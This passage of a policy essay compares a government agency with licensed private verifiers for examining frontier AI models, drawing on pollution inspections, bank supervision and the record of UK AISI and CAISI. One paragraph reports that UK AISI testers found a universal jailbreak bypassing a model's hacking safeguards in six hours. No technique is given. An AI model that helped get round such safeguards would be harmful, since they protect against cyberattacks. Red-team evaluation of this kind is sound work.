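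J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment covering 960 highly polluting plants. The state regulator treated 479 as usual and gave the other 481 extra inspections. Each of the 481 plants got one in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, for an average of about three a year. Random selection decided which plants got the extra inspections, so officials couldn't choose where they went. The extra inspections more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants complied only slightly better.

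Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, did so little because they often went to the wrong plants. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on these visits than on those the regulator chose itself. When officials could decide, they inspected half the plants less than once a year and visited those they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that a targeted inspection reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the experiment measured the weak effect of the random visits directly.

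An AI examiner should therefore be free to drop an unproductive test and follow up a suspicious log, which Apollo can't easily do at OpenAI because its contract fixes the claims it assesses. But the examiner also needs information about where to look. Even in Gujarat, the regulator had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. An AI examiner would need incident reports, records from the developer's monitoring systems and tips from employees. Some random checks would still be worthwhile, because an examiner who looks only where they expect trouble won't discover problems elsewhere.

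### The record of the AI institutes

UK AISI and CAISI have government staff but lack most of an examiner's powers. Their record is therefore better evidence of what public experts can find than of what they could achieve with legal backing.

Government examiners can clearly find serious faults. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around its release in April 2026. UK AISI judged the model the best in the world at individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release it to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests, but UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards.

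OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI couldn't properly test that version, so the public had a government finding that the safeguards had failed and only the company's account of the repair. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, acknowledged that the repair may have worked and that OpenAI also monitors accounts and bans suspicious users. He objected that a company could release such a model without an independent check, and had no obligation to heed the findings if there was one.

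A private evaluator in UK AISI's position would have had the same problem. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, and METR couldn't verify OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring system. UK AISI lacked the right to delay the release until it had tested the final version. Giving that right to officials is easier than giving it to a private organisation, because courts and voters can hold officials to account for misusing it.

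Even within a single government, access has depended on the developer. In April 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. But CISA, the agency that protects American civilian networks from hackers, reportedly didn't have it, even though UK AISI did.

Britain gave the taskforce that became UK AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, while Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 to set up the institute that became CAISI. This August, METR announced funding commitments of about seven times CAISI's sum. So a government examiner doesn't always have more money than a private auditor, and a legislature can keep an examiner weak by underfunding it, without changing the law.

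Political appointments can also disrupt a technical agency, as they have at CAISI. The Commerce Department had reportedly chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director, but reversed the decision while he was completing the paperwork to start. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall had managed government research, and Burns's past employers could have raised questions about his independence. But specialists with offers from AI companies may hesitate to apply if the government might withdraw the job before they start.

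### What bank examiners have that AI examiners would lack

Bank examiners work with a detailed manual and a rating scale that every bank knows. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant. Few AI standards are this settled, so an examiner who wants to stop a release would often have to defend the standard as well as the finding. Examiners can hesitate even when the rule is clear. Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. This broke a federal regulation, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

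The older industries also change more slowly. A bank examination every 12 or 18 months is usually enough, but at SVB it wasn't. The bank grew so quickly that it passed $100 billion in assets in early 2021 and moved to a different group of supervisors. The new team expanded from about 8 people to 20 and needed time to get to know the bank. It also inherited a satisfactory rating, and staff wondered whether it was reasonable to change it so soon. Leading AI developers replace their main models within months, so their examiners would be in this position nearly all the time.

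The most important difference is that banks fail often enough for researchers to check which examiners were right. Suppose a careless AI reviewer leaves each of five developers with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a careful one reduces it to 0.1%. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.99^50, or about 61%, under the careless reviewer and 0.999^50, or about 95%, under the careful one. Someone who initially thought the reviewer equally likely to be careless or careful would still put the chance of carelessness at 39% after ten years without a catastrophe.

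Smaller failures, such as a jailbreak that appears a week after a clean report, happen more often and would show sooner how well a reviewer performs. But a reviewer could be excellent at preventing these and still miss a rarer, more dangerous fault.

### An agency or licensed verifiers?

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and companies have to buy oversight from private regulators. These regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving those outcomes. The government licenses them and can withdraw a licence if the results are poor. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are a version of this idea.

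Supporters of private verifiers argue that a market can keep up with AI better than an agency can. A private verifier can pay specialists as much as a developer would and adopt a new test without waiting for an official rule. Several verifiers will also try different methods, while an agency may settle on one. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise, capacity and agility. Fathom (2026) says the verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

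The weakest part of the argument for private verifiers is that the government can hold them accountable for results. It can withdraw a licence for bad results only once it sees them, and a catastrophe may not happen for decades. Until then, verifiers depend for their income on developers, who can tell immediately which verifiers are strict. Countrywide's change of regulator shows that companies will choose who oversees them when they can. If one government agency reviews every model, developers can't switch to a more lenient reviewer.

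Supporters of verifiers can reply that an agency's failures are just as hard to see. Nobody outside the Federal Reserve knew that SVB's examiners were too slow until the bank collapsed, and even if Congress had known, it couldn't have given the job to another central bank. With several verifiers, the government can at least compare them. It could also assign verifiers to developers itself, which would keep most of the market's expertise and remove verifiers' incentive to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act as introduced doesn't do this, but a system of licensed verifiers could.

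Critics also worry about delays. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, warned in September that if only a few organisations qualify as verifiers and each takes months to schedule, the shortage would work like a ban. It proposes that verifiers publish their waiting times and give written reasons for a rejection, and that developers be able to take evidence from one verifier to another. The first two measures would be useful under either system. The third would save work but also make it easier to leave a strict verifier. The newsletter partly acknowledges this risk, warning that developers might shop for an agreeable verifier.

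An agency could cause the same delays, since it would be the only reviewer. But the number of reviews could be manageable. If five developers each submitted six new or substantially changed models a year, and each review kept one team busy for 30 days, the agency would need about two and a half teams working all year. Finding staff would be harder, because each team would need experts in biology, hacking and model behaviour, who could earn far more at the companies they were examining. Some of them would also need security clearances.

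The government could avoid part of this choice by appointing private experts for particular reviews, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. The developer wouldn't choose or pay them, and the agency wouldn't have to keep every kind of specialist on staff, though it would still need enough staff of its own to recognise good work. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where their departments lacked money and skilled people, and an agency that can't judge its contractors' reports is in a similar position.

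Only a government can force a developer to act on a review, whoever conducts it. Fathom itself asked for the FRONTIER Act to give officials more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. SVB's examiners had such powers but kept collecting evidence instead of using them, and nobody at the Federal Reserve had to say publicly that they were waiting. A law could make such delays harder by attaching a consequence to every serious finding. For example, if a developer hadn't fixed a fault within 60 days, a restriction on the model would begin automatically unless a named official signed a published decision to postpone it. Developers would object that examiners sometimes make mistakes, so they would need a quick way to appeal.
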